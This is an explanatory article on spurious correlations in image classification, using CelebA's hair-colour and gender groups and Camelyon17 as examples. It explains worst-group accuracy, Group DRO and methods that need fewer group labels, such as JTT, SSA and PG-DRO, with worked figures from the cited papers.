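# CelebA and Camelyon17 as tests of robustness to spurious correlations

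## Groups, spurious attributes and worst-group accuracy

Machine-learning researchers use the image datasets CelebA and Camelyon17 to test whether a model relies on the right features and keeps working on unfamiliar data. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, labelled with attributes such as hair colour, smiling and gender. Blond hair is more common among the women in CelebA than among the men, so a model trained to predict hair colour may rely on gender. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, and the usual task is to detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. A model may rely on the colours that one hospital's stains and scanners produce, and then fail on tissue from other hospitals.

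In the hair-colour task, gender is a spurious attribute, which is a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but is not needed for the task.

### An invented example

Most photographs of cows show pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) uses this example to explain the problem. A model trained to tell the animals apart may learn to rely on the background, and then label a cow on sand as a camel. The made-up numbers below describe one such model on 10,000 test photographs, with the same mix of animals and backgrounds as its training data.

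| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| **Cow** | 4,900 photographs, 4,704 correct (96%) | 100 photographs, 40 correct (40%) |
| **Camel** | 300 photographs, 150 correct (50%) | 4,700 photographs, 4,606 correct (98%) |

Each cell is a group, which contains all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. Cows on grass and camels on sand are the majority groups, where the usual pattern holds. Cows on sand and camels on grass are the minority groups.

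The model gets 9,500 of the 10,000 photographs right, so its average accuracy is 95%. Average accuracy counts every photograph equally, which means that large groups dominate it. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst on, here 40%. *NeuronTune* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which Acc(g) is the accuracy on the test examples of group g:

worst-group accuracy = min over all groups g of Acc(g)

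Some researchers also report the plain mean of the group accuracies, which is 71% in the example. Delzer and Bender (2026) use this mean as their main measure in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, arguing that it requires no assumption about which group matters most.

Worst-group accuracy matters partly because it sets a lower limit on the model's accuracy when the group proportions change. If a new collection of photographs contains the four groups in different proportions, but the photographs within each group look much as before, the model's accuracy on it is a weighted average of the four group accuracies. It could be anywhere from 40% to 98%, depending on the mix. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) apply the same reasoning to losses in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, where the worst-case loss over all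 mixtures of the groups equals the loss of the worst group.

### Why ordinary training finds the background

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. A loss function assigns each prediction a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse, and ERM looks for the model with the smallest average penalty over the training examples. Split by group, the quantity it minimizes is

average loss = Σ (n_g / n) × (average loss in group g)

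where n_g is the number of examples in group g and n is the total. Cows on sand have a weight of 1%. In terms of accuracy, one extra percentage point on cows on grass is worth 49 photographs, the same as raising cows on sand from 40% to 89%.

A rule that ignores the animal and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand would classify 9,600 photographs correctly. Its 96% accuracy is higher than that of the model in the table, but it would misclassify every photograph in both minority groups. A model that recognized the animal 94% of the time on any background would have the lowest average accuracy of the three but by far the highest worst-group accuracy.

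This arithmetic explains why relying on the background raises the average loss so little, but not why training produces a model that does so, since a model that recognized the animals perfectly would have an even lower average loss. Most accounts also cite simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit simple patterns before complicated ones. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point out that the ERM objective contains no term for the spurious attribute, so the model will use the attribute if it is strongly correlated with the label and easier to learn. However, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), models also learn spurious features that are no easier than the relevant ones, and tend to do so when the relevant features are noisier.

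LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a network learns a simple spurious feature ahead of the true rule in one small setting. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, which neither number reveals alone. The third number agrees with the label in most examples (the majority) and disagrees in a small fraction (the minority). The remaining numbers are noise. A two-layer network is trained on this data by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps. The weights on the third number grow exponentially fast, ahead of the weights for the true rule. Once the network classifies the majority examples by a wide margin, learning slows, with the true rule still suppressed. As d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and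 0% on the minority. This happens with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule if the third number were absent.

The theorem requires λ to shrink towards zero as d grows, which makes the correlation extreme. A fixed λ is closer to a real dataset with a small but steady minority. For this case, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule without forgetting the spurious one.

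How much data is enough? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A model has a fixed cost L, the number of bits it takes to describe the model, and a cost D for each training example, which is higher the worse the model predicts. With N examples the total is L + N × D, and the idealized learner picks the model with the smallest total. A background rule is cheap to describe but predicts a little worse than a rule about animals. The animal rule becomes the better choice once

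N > (L_animal − L_background) / (D_background − D_animal)

More data can stop a learner from relying on a simple spurious feature, but Marty and colleagues also describe a case in which more data hurts. If the input contains complex clues to its source that improve prediction, a learner with enough data will start to use them and may then fail on inputs from a new source. Their experiments on coloured handwritten digits with artificial watermarks followed the predicted pattern. The experimenters could control how complex each feature was in those images, which isn't possible with images of faces or tissue.

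Large networks can also memorize the few minority examples they see, so high training accuracy doesn't reveal poor performance on new examples from those groups. Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Of its 4,795 training images, only 56 show waterbirds on land. A network trained with ERM reached 100% accuracy on every group in the training data, but on new images it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

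### Group labels, model selection and seeds

An obvious remedy is to use group information during training. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. It requires labels that identify each example's group. CelebA's annotators labelled both hair colour and gender, so these group labels are already available. For other datasets, someone has to produce them, often by hand.

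Methods differ in how many group labels they use. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compare algorithms in three settings: with the attribute known for both training and validation data, known for validation data only, and known for neither. The middle setting is easy to overlook. A method can ignore group labels during training and still depend on them for model selection, which means choosing the hyperparameters and the stopping point by a score on validation data. (Hyperparameters are the settings that training does not adjust by itself, such as the size of each step.)

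The score used to select a model can greatly affect its worst-group accuracy. In the invented example, selecting by average accuracy would pick the rule that uses only the ground. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which selecting by average validation accuracy, without group labels, reduced worst-group test accuracy by over 20%.

One weakness of selecting models by worst-group accuracy is that the worst group is often tiny. With 100 photographs of cows on sand and a true accuracy of 40%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 0.2 points for the average over 10,000 photographs. Delzer and Bender deliberately worked with scarce data, in which each of the smallest groups had two validation images. Accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and they concluded that the shortage made model selection unreliable.

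Results also vary with the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. With only one run per method, a reader cannot tell whether the gap between two methods is larger than the gap between two seeds of the same method. Yang and colleagues tried 16 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm, picked the best on validation data, and reran it with three seeds to report a mean and a standard deviation.

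### What "spurious" and "confounder" mean

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but machine-learning researchers rarely use the term that way. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on the subject and found 12 that used a causal definition. Many more called a correlation spurious if it fails to generalize to new data (126 papers) or is irrelevant to the task (104 papers). Others based their definition on social harm or on what a human would use, and some combined several definitions.

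The definition above, a correlated property that the task does not call for, is based on relevance, so whether a property is spurious is partly a judgement about the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* observes that if someone wanted to sort birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's shape spurious. The same survey separates correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds living near water, from those that arise only from how someone collected the data, such as one photographer's signature appearing on all the waterbird pictures.

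"Confounder" is harder to define. In causal inference, a confounder is typically a common cause of the two things being studied. Age, for example, can affect both who gets a treatment and who survives, producing a correlation between treatment and survival even if the treatment does nothing. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) found no consensus on a formal definition and tested several candidates. They settled on a variable that belongs to some minimal set of variables sufficient to remove the bias when an analyst controls for them.

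In the literature on CelebA and Camelyon17, "confounder" usually means an attribute that is correlated with the label, whether or not it has been shown to cause anything. Delzer and Bender use the word for gender in CelebA and for the hospital in a version of Camelyon17 that they resampled. The confounder in the causal sense can be a different variable. If a bird's characteristics determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird, those characteristics are the confounder in the causal sense, but in many machine-learning papers it would be the background.

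### How much an attribute reveals

*UNMASK* (2026) defines a label y and an attribute value a as spuriously correlated when P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y). In its example, half of the photographs show cows, but 94% of the photographs taken on grass do. This definition is purely statistical, so for the label "camel" it would cover the animal's hump as well as the sand under its feet. Deciding which of the two is spurious requires a judgement about the task.

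Mutual information puts a number on the strength of the relationship. It measures how much uncertainty about the label disappears once the attribute is known:

I(A; Y) = Σ p(a, y) × log₂ [ p(a, y) / ( p(a) × p(y) ) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of attribute and label, where p(a, y) is the share of examples with that combination, and p(a) and p(y) are the overall shares of the attribute value and the label. If the attribute and label are independent, p(a, y) equals p(a) × p(y), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. For cows on grass the term is 0.49 × log₂(0.49 / 0.26), or about 0.45, and the four terms add up to about 0.76 bits. With equal numbers of cows and camels, the label has 1 bit of uncertainty, so knowing the background removes about three quarters of that uncertainty.

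To compare datasets, Yang and colleagues use a normalized version, 2 I(A; Y) / (H(Y) + H(A)), where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of each variable. It ranges from 0, when the variables are independent, to 1, when each determines the other. Both versions describe the data rather than the model, so an attribute may be highly informative about the label even if a particular model doesn't use it to make predictions.

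### New proportions and new sources

Mutual information also helps to separate two problems that are often both called robustness. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) describe data as a mixture of domains, where a domain is the source or subpopulation that an example comes from. The two problems are subpopulation shift, where every test domain also appears in training but the proportions change, and domain generalization, where the test domains are absent from training.

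CelebA tests subpopulation shift by measuring how well a model does on blond men, who are present but rare in the training data. In its standard form, Camelyon17 tests domain generalization, since the model trains on tissue from some hospitals and is tested on tissue from a hospital not in the training data.

Koh and colleagues typically measure performance on the worst domain under subpopulation shift, and average performance on the unseen domains in domain generalization. Training can give more weight to examples from a rare group, but no weighting can add examples from a hospital that contributed none. A model may also do poorly on an unseen hospital even when the mutual information between hospital and label is zero, because the hospital's images may look different from anything in training. The guarantee behind worst-group accuracy covers every new mixture of the groups in the test,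 but not an unseen hospital.

The two settings sometimes overlap. Koh and colleagues mention test domains that appear in training, but very rarely. Yang and colleagues use "subpopulation shift" more broadly, to include attributes missing from the training data.

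## CelebA hair colour and gender: the four groups and the Group DRO experiment

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, created CelebA to train a system that finds a face in a photograph and then predicts its attributes. They selected the images from CelebFaces, an existing set of celebrity photographs. A professional labelling company marked each image with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as Blond_Hair, Smiling and Male, and with the positions of five points on the face. *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018) reports 202,599 images of 10,177 people, about 20 per person.

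The official split puts each person's images in only one of the training, validation and test sets. The training set has the first 8,000 people, the validation set has another 1,000, and the test set has the rest. A model therefore can't score well on the test set by recognizing celebrities it saw in training.

Liu and colleagues reported one accuracy per attribute, measured over all the test images. Their system reached 95% for blond hair and 98% for gender. The 95% for hair is less impressive given that a program that always answered "not blond" would be right on 87% of the test images. That figure also doesn't show how accurate the system was on blond men, who make up less than 1% of the test set.

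Five years later, Sagawa and colleagues turned the dataset into a benchmark for spurious correlations. They kept the official split and used Blond_Hair as the label and Male as the spurious attribute. They called the other class "dark" hair, but it contains everyone the annotators did not mark as blond, including people with grey hair or no hair.

### The four groups

Two values of the label and two of the spurious attribute give four groups. *ExMap* (2024), which proposes a way to find groups without group labels, lists their sizes in each part of the split:

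| | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | 71,629 | 66,874 | 22,880 | 1,387 | 162,770 |
| **Validation** | 8,535 | 8,276 | 2,874 | 182 | 19,867 |
| **Test** | 9,767 | 7,535 | 2,480 | 180 | 19,962 |

Kutsuna (2023), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts*, gives the same four training counts. The dataset is split by person, although *ExMap* suggests that the split is probably random because the proportions are so similar in the training, validation and test sets. The proportions do differ a little, since 25% of the women in the validation set are blond, compared with 20% in the test set.

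In the training set, 24% of the women are blond (22,880 of 94,509) and 2% of the men (1,387 of 68,261). Blond people make up 15% of the training images, and 94% of them are women.

Three quarters of the women in CelebA are not blond, and non-blond women are the largest of the four groups. This is easy to get wrong because most blond people in the dataset are women. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) describes blond women as 44% of the data and non-blond women as 14%, but the two figures should be swapped.

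### Class imbalance and gender

The mutual information between hair colour and gender in the training set is 0.058 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), or 0.084 bits. The uncertainty about hair colour is 0.42 nats, so knowing someone's gender removes about 14% of it. In the invented example of cows and camels, knowing the background removed about three quarters of the uncertainty about the animal.

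Gender alone is a poor predictor of hair colour. Labelling every woman blond and every man not blond would be correct for only 55% of the training images, while labelling everyone not blond would be correct for 85%. Even for a woman, the best guess from gender alone is "not blond". Gender helps a model mainly when hair colour is hard to see, for example in dim light.

Bayes' rule shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that the hair in a photograph is k times as likely to belong to a blond person as to a non-blond person of the same gender. To make as few errors as possible, a model should answer "blond" only when k is greater than the ratio of non-blond to blond people. The training counts give these thresholds:

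| | Gender ignored | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training data as it is** | 5.7 | 3.1 | 48 |
| **Both hair classes given equal total weight** | 1 | 0.55 | 8.4 |

If blond hair were equally common among men and women, the threshold would be 5.7 for everyone, because few people are blond. The correlation with gender lowers it to 3.1 for women and raises it to 48 for men. When a model classifies a blond man as not blond, both class imbalance and the correlation with gender have pushed it towards that answer, and we can't tell from the error alone how much each contributed.

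Giving the two classes equal weight removes the class imbalance but not the correlation with gender, so the threshold for men is still about 15 times the threshold for women. Equal weighting also makes gender more useful as a shortcut. On the reweighted data, calling all women blond and all men not blond would score 71%, compared with 50% for giving everyone the same answer.

Comparing blond men with blond women helps to separate the effect of gender from that of label rarity, since both groups have the rare label. Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, trained an ordinary network on the hair-colour task. Its worst-group accuracy was 41.0%, and the mean of its four group accuracies was 80.4%. For the mean to be that high, every other group, including blond women, must have scored above 80%. Label rarity can't explain a gap of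 about 40 points between two groups with the same label. Gender may not explain the whole gap either, because men's hair is often shorter and may be harder to classify.

### How Group DRO works

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) takes a set of distributions that might occur in use and minimizes the loss on the one where the model's loss is highest. Researchers often define the set as all distributions within a certain distance of the training distribution. According to Sagawa and colleagues, this can make training too pessimistic because the set includes implausible distributions. Group DRO limits the set to mixtures of the known groups. Others had already used it for changes in label frequencies and data sources, and Sagawa and colleagues applied it to large neural networks that can fit their training data perfectly.

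Let θ stand for the network's weights and L_g(θ) for its average training loss on group g. The objective is

minimize over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

An equivalent form replaces the maximum with a set of group weights q_g, which are never negative and add up to 1:

minimize over θ: max over q of Σ q_g × L_g(θ)

The two forms have the same value, since no mixture of the groups is worse than the worst group, but the second is easier to optimize gradually. Training alternates between changing the group weights and changing the network:

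1. Give every group the same weight, which is 1/4 in CelebA.
2. Choose a group at random, with equal chances, and draw a training example from it.
3. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's weight. Then return to step 2.

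Groups with high losses gain weight exponentially. If η is 0.01 and the loss on blond men stays 1 unit above the loss on non-blond women, the weight of blond men relative to non-blond women grows by a factor of 2.7 after 100 updates to each group and by a factor of 148 after 500. Once the network improves on blond men, their weight grows more slowly, and it falls if another group has a higher loss.

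An earlier algorithm for Group DRO picked the group with the worst average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, so their version changes the group weights gradually. It takes less than 5% longer to run than ordinary training. They proved that its error after T steps is at most proportional to 1/√T, so four times as many steps halve the bound. The proof doesn't apply to neural networks because it requires a convex loss, which has no local minima other than the global one.

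A simpler alternative is to fix the group weights in advance, in inverse proportion to group size. Each blond man in CelebA would then count about 52 times as much as each non-blond woman. For convex losses, some choice of fixed weights always gives the same model as Group DRO. For non-convex losses, there may be no such choice. Sagawa and colleagues constructed an example with two data points in which one model has a loss of at most 0.6 on both points, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a model with a loss of 1.0 on one of them.

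Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training loss and test loss. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added a term to each group's training loss:

minimize over θ: max over g of [ L_g(θ) + C/√n_g ]

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and C is a hyperparameter, tried at whole numbers from 0 to 5. With C = 1, the adjustment adds 0.027 to the loss of blond men and less than 0.004 to the loss of non-blond women. Blond men therefore count as the worst group until their training loss is slightly below every other group's. In ERM, the same term would only add a constant to the average loss, so it would not change training.

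### The CelebA results

Sagawa and colleagues trained a pretrained ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image-classification network, on the hair-colour task with both ERM and Group DRO, using three settings. In the first, standard training, they ran 50 epochs (passes through the training data) with a weak L2 penalty of λ = 0.0001. An L2 penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared network weights to the loss, which discourages the large weights that a network may need to fit every example. In the second setting they raised λ to 0.1. In the third they kept λ at 0.0001 but stopped after one epoch.

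| | ERM: average | Group DRO: average | ERM: worst group | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard training** | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| **Strong L2 penalty** | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| **Early stopping** | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Group DRO brought no improvement with standard training. Both networks reached at least 99.9% training accuracy on every group. When the loss is close to zero on every group, the average loss and the worst-group loss are both close to zero, so a network that is nearly optimal for ERM is also nearly optimal for Group DRO. The algorithm multiplies a group's weight by exp(0) = 1 when its loss is zero, and there is almost no gradient left for the weight to scale up.

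Under Group DRO, worst-group accuracy fell from 100% on the training photographs to 41.1% on new photographs in the test set, while average accuracy fell only from 100% to 94.7%. Reweighting the training losses cannot fix this as long as the network can fit all the blond men in the training set without learning what blond hair looks like on men.

A strong L2 penalty prevents the network from fitting every training example, so the two objectives lead to different compromises. ERM leaves errors where they add least to the average loss, and its worst-group accuracy was only 40.4% in training and 37.8% on the test set. With Group DRO, worst-group accuracy was 93.4% in training and 86.7% on the test set. Early stopping had a similar effect. Without Group DRO, regularization lowered accuracy on the smallest group, blond men, and after one epoch of ERM the network recognized only a quarter of them.

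The adjustment for group size added little on CelebA. With the strong L2 penalty, it raised worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8%, compared with a rise from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues attribute the small gain to the L2 penalty, which had already made the gaps between training and test similar across CelebA's groups.

Average accuracy was 2.3 points lower with Group DRO than with ERM under the strong penalty, and 2.8 points lower with early stopping. Under the strong penalty, Group DRO made about 460 more errors on the test set of 19,962 images but classified 88 more blond men correctly. ERM is better for labelling a large collection with as few mistakes as possible, but a user who needs similar reliability for every group would prefer Group DRO.

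In a broader comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and the stopping point separately for each method, using worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Worst-group accuracy was 47.8% for ERM, 83.3% for fixed weights and 88.9% for Group DRO. Average accuracy was 94.9% for ERM and 92.9% for the other two methods. Most of the improvement on the worst group therefore came from giving rare groups more weight. Group DRO's adaptive weights added 5.6 points, equivalent to classifying ten more photographs of blond men correctly.

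Later experiments agree closely on Group DRO's worst-group accuracy but less closely on ERM's. Seo and colleagues averaged three runs and measured 87.9% for Group DRO and 41.0% for ERM. Le and colleagues averaged five runs and measured 88.7% and 49.7%. The apparent benefit of Group DRO therefore ranges from 39 to 47 points, mostly because the ERM results differ.

Undersampling, a simpler method, performed about as well as Group DRO in *Bias Mimicking* (2022), which used a version of the hair-colour task with a stronger gender correlation. Undersampling discards images from the larger groups until all the groups are the same size. Its mean group accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 90.4% for Group DRO, and its accuracy on the minority groups alone was 88.5%, compared with 89.4%. *Bias Mimicking* attributes the strong result to hair colour being easy to predict, and undersampling did considerably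 worse on the paper's other datasets. In the standard CelebA split, undersampling would keep only 5,548 of the 162,770 training images. The paper also notes that Group DRO needs careful tuning of both the L2 penalty and the group adjustment.

The group labels used by Group DRO also have to describe the right attribute. To test how precise the labels must be, Sagawa and colleagues repeated the experiment with Wearing_Lipstick in place of Male and added four irrelevant attributes (eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face), which produced 64 groups instead of four. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, which is 8 points below the result with the correct groups but 41 points above ERM with the same penalty. A closely related attribute can evidently stand in for gender, but someone still has to suspect that gender, or something like it, is the problem. Methods that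 need fewer group labels are meant to remove this requirement.

Kim, Lim and Song (2022) argue in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* that Group DRO can reach a low loss on every group by learning only some of the relevant features. Their example is a model that recognizes ducks by their webbed feet but fails on a swimming duck. Their variant of Group DRO measures the group losses after shifting the network's weights slightly in the direction that most increases the average loss. This favours solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change a little, which Kim and colleagues associate with learning a wider range of features.

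### Other labels and attributes in CelebA

CelebA has 40 attributes, which give hundreds of possible pairs of label and spurious attribute, so "results on CelebA" can refer to many different tasks. Seo and colleagues kept gender as the spurious attribute and trained networks on 22 different labels. The table below shows some of their results, averaged over three runs. The last column is the mean of the four group accuracies.

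| Label | ERM: worst group | Group DRO: worst group | Group DRO: mean of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wearing hat** | 85.1% | 94.7% | 96.8% |
| **Bangs** | 76.9% | 92.1% | 94.5% |
| **Blond hair** | 41.0% | 87.9% | 91.4% |
| **Pale skin** | 36.6% | 87.7% | 90.6% |
| **Pointy nose** | 25.8% | 63.8% | 70.7% |
| **No beard** | 13.3% | 36.7% | 77.9% |
| **Wearing necklace** | 2.7% | 24.3% | 62.9% |
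| **Heavy makeup** | 17.4% | 21.4% | 72.7% |

Group DRO's worst-group accuracy ranges from 21% to 95% depending on the target label, even though the spurious attribute, the photographs and the method stay the same. A new method that scored 60% would be far above Group DRO on heavy makeup and far below it on hats. The gain over ERM isn't comparable between labels either. It is 47 points for blond hair but less than 10 for hats, where ERM's worst-group accuracy is already high. *Bias Mimicking* left out the heavy-makeup task, citing "serious problems with the benchmark".

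Some of these labels are hard to predict for reasons unrelated to gender. Liu and colleagues' system predicted the hat label correctly on 99% of the test images, but the pointy-nose label on only 72% and the necklace label on 71%. Low worst-group accuracy on pointy noses may be due to a vague label as much as to a reliance on gender.

The size of the smallest group also differs, and for some attributes it is much smaller than the group of blond men. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that men make up 99.96% of the 6,642 CelebA training images showing a moustache, which leaves about three images of women. For five o'clock shadow, men make up 99.91% of 18,177 images, which leaves about 16 of women.

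Le and colleagues kept hair colour as the label but tested beard, age, makeup, lipstick and pale skin as spurious attributes alongside gender. *Echoes* (2023) used three labels, each with several spurious attributes at once. With narrow eyes as the label, its method reached 48.3% on the worst group. The method of Seo and colleagues reached 73.2% on the same label, but gender was the only spurious attribute, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Gender is itself the label in *SwordBench* and in some experiments in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022).

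Papers that use the same pair may still report different measures. *Debiasify* (2024) lists a mean group accuracy of 62.89% for Group DRO on necklaces, while the worst-group accuracy in the table by Seo and colleagues is 24.3%. *Learning from Failure* (2020) reports accuracy on "bias-conflicting" samples, those that go against the usual pattern, and measures it on the validation set instead of the test set.

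In CelebA, it isn't obvious which samples those are. *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization* (2021) gives blond men as its example. *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022) selects images in which the label and gender do not match, which for hair colour would also include non-blond women. Non-blond women are the largest group in the dataset, and they would determine 98% of the score if every validation photograph counted equally.

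The training images can differ too. *HSFM* (2026) uses two versions of the hair-colour task, both with gender as the spurious attribute. One has a balanced split between blond and non-blond people. The other, CelebA\*, has 5,000 training images each of blond women and non-blond men, 100 each of blond men and non-blond women, and 100 test images from every group. Labelling every woman blond and every man non-blond would be right for 98% of the training images in CelebA\*, compared with 55% in the standard split used by Sagawa and colleagues. Gender carries about 0.60 nats of information about hair colour in CelebA\*, ten times as much as in the standard split.

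## Methods that need fewer group labels, tested on CelebA

On CelebA, Group DRO requires gender labels for all 162,770 training images, and for the 19,867 validation images used for tuning. Several methods that use group labels only for the validation images match its worst-group accuracy of about 89% on hair colour. Without any group labels, they score much lower.

### Upweighting the mistakes of a first model

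*Learning from Failure* starts with an experiment on coloured handwritten digits. In the training images, each digit almost always appeared in its own colour. A network trained to name the digit was right on 50% of test images in which colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96% after training on uncorrelated data. When the task was to name the colour, the correlation did no harm. The paper concludes that an attribute becomes a harmful shortcut only if it is easier to learn than the label. In the harmful cases, the network learned the images that fit the pattern first and the exceptions later.

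The method uses this delay to find the exceptions without group labels. It trains two networks side by side:

1. The first network should rely on the shortcut. Its loss is (1 − p^q) / q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, −log p, this multiplies each example's gradient by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient, while one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The network therefore concentrates on the examples it already finds easy.
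2. The second network uses the usual loss, but gives each example a weight of loss₁ / (loss₁ + loss₂), where the two losses are those of the first and second network.

If the first network has a loss of 2.0 on a photo of a blond man and the second has a loss of 0.5, the photo gets a weight of 0.8. A photo of a non-blond man with losses of 0.05 and 0.2 gets a weight of 0.2.

On CelebA, *Learning from Failure* measured accuracy on images that go against the usual pattern, which is not the same as worst-group accuracy. Its method reached 81.2%, compared with 52.5% for an ordinary network and 83.4% for Group DRO. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) measured a worst-group accuracy of 77.2% for the *Learning from Failure* method.

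Their own method, JTT, is simpler:

1. Train an ordinary network for a few epochs and list the training images it misclassifies.
2. Train a second network on all the images, repeating each one on the list λ times per epoch, where λ is a hyperparameter.

The first network's training has to stop early, because a fully trained network would make almost no mistakes on its training images. On CelebA, the list of mistakes included 95% of the blond men in the training set, but they made up 9% of the list. These figures imply a list of about 14,000 images, and roughly three quarters of them showed blond women. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues suspect that blond women appear so often because the blond label is rare.

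JTT corrects for class imbalance as well as for gender. Its list of mistakes contains nearly all the blond men but only about half of the blond women, so upweighting the list weakens the correlation between blond hair and gender. If each mistake counted 20 times, the average blond man would count about 19 times and the average blond woman about 10 times.

JTT raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 47.2% to 81.1% but lowered average accuracy from 95.6% to 88.0%, equivalent to about 1,500 more errors on the test set.

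Keeping the list fixed seems to matter. A related method, CVaR DRO, minimizes the average loss over whichever small share of the training images currently has the highest losses. When that share was set to 0.852%, the proportion of blond men in the training set, the upweighted set included only 13% of them. The method's worst-group accuracy was 64.4%.

### Guessing the attribute from a few examples

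JTT uses the validation group labels only for tuning. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, also use them to train a model that guesses the spurious attribute. Their method, SSA, works as follows on CelebA:

1. Split the validation images, whose gender labels are known, into one part for training a gender predictor and another for checking it.
2. Train the predictor on the first part. Add training images on which it is already confident, treating its guesses as correct.
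3. Set a separate confidence threshold for each group, so that every group contributes a similar number of images.
4. Use the predictor to guess gender in training images it has not learned from. Repeat with different splits until every training image has a guess.
5. Run Group DRO with the guessed groups, and tune it with the true group labels of the validation images.

The separate thresholds prevent the large groups from dominating. In a run with 5% of the validation labels, a single threshold admitted 45,897 non-blond women and 712 blond men. Separate thresholds admitted between 501 and 716 images from each group, and the predictor's accuracy on blond men rose from 67.8% to 75.7%.

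SSA reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.8% with all the validation labels and 86.7% with 5% of them. The smaller set has about 990 images and includes only eight blond men. SSA used four of them to train the predictor and four to check it. Group DRO evidently tolerates many wrong group labels, since the predictor misclassified the gender of a quarter of the blond men.

Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, keep the predictor's uncertainty instead of forcing a choice. In their method, PG-DRO, a photograph of a blond person who is 70% likely to be a man counts as 0.7 of an example among blond men and 0.3 among blond women. The loss of group g becomes

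L_g = Σ Q_ig × loss_i / Σ Q_ig

where Q_ig is the probability that image i belongs to group g, and both sums run over all training images. PG-DRO then minimizes the largest group loss, with the same adjustment for group size as Group DRO. If every probability is 0 or 1, the two methods are identical.

PG-DRO's worst-group accuracy was 90.0% with all the validation labels and 89.4% with 5% of them. To isolate the effect of the probabilities, Ghosal and Li also ran Group DRO with definite group labels guessed by the same predictor, which gave 88.6% and 87.5%, respectively. With an SSA-style predictor and all the validation labels, however, both versions scored 89.8%.

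PG-DRO also scored 1.3 points higher than Group DRO with true group labels, but that gap amounts to only two or three of the 180 blond men in the test set. The standard deviations over three runs were 0.9 points for PG-DRO and 1.5 for Group DRO, so the lead may be due to chance. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) extends PG-DRO by training the attribute predictor and the main network together.

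### Balancing groups or classes

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested whether such elaborate methods are necessary. They compared four simple methods. Two use undersampling, which they call subsampling, to make either all classes or all groups the same size. The other two keep every image but draw images from small classes, or small groups, more often.

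On CelebA, subsampling by class leaves 24,267 images of each hair class, and subsampling by group leaves 1,387 images of each group. Subsampling by group removes the correlation between hair color and gender. Subsampling by class requires no gender labels in training, but it leaves hair color correlated with gender, as the Bayes' rule calculation above showed.

On CelebA, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%, subsampling by group 85.6%, reweighting by group 84.3%, reweighting by class 82.9% and subsampling by class 79.9%. JTT scored 75.6%, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points over five runs. The differences were not statistically significant, either among the methods that use group labels in training or among those that do not.

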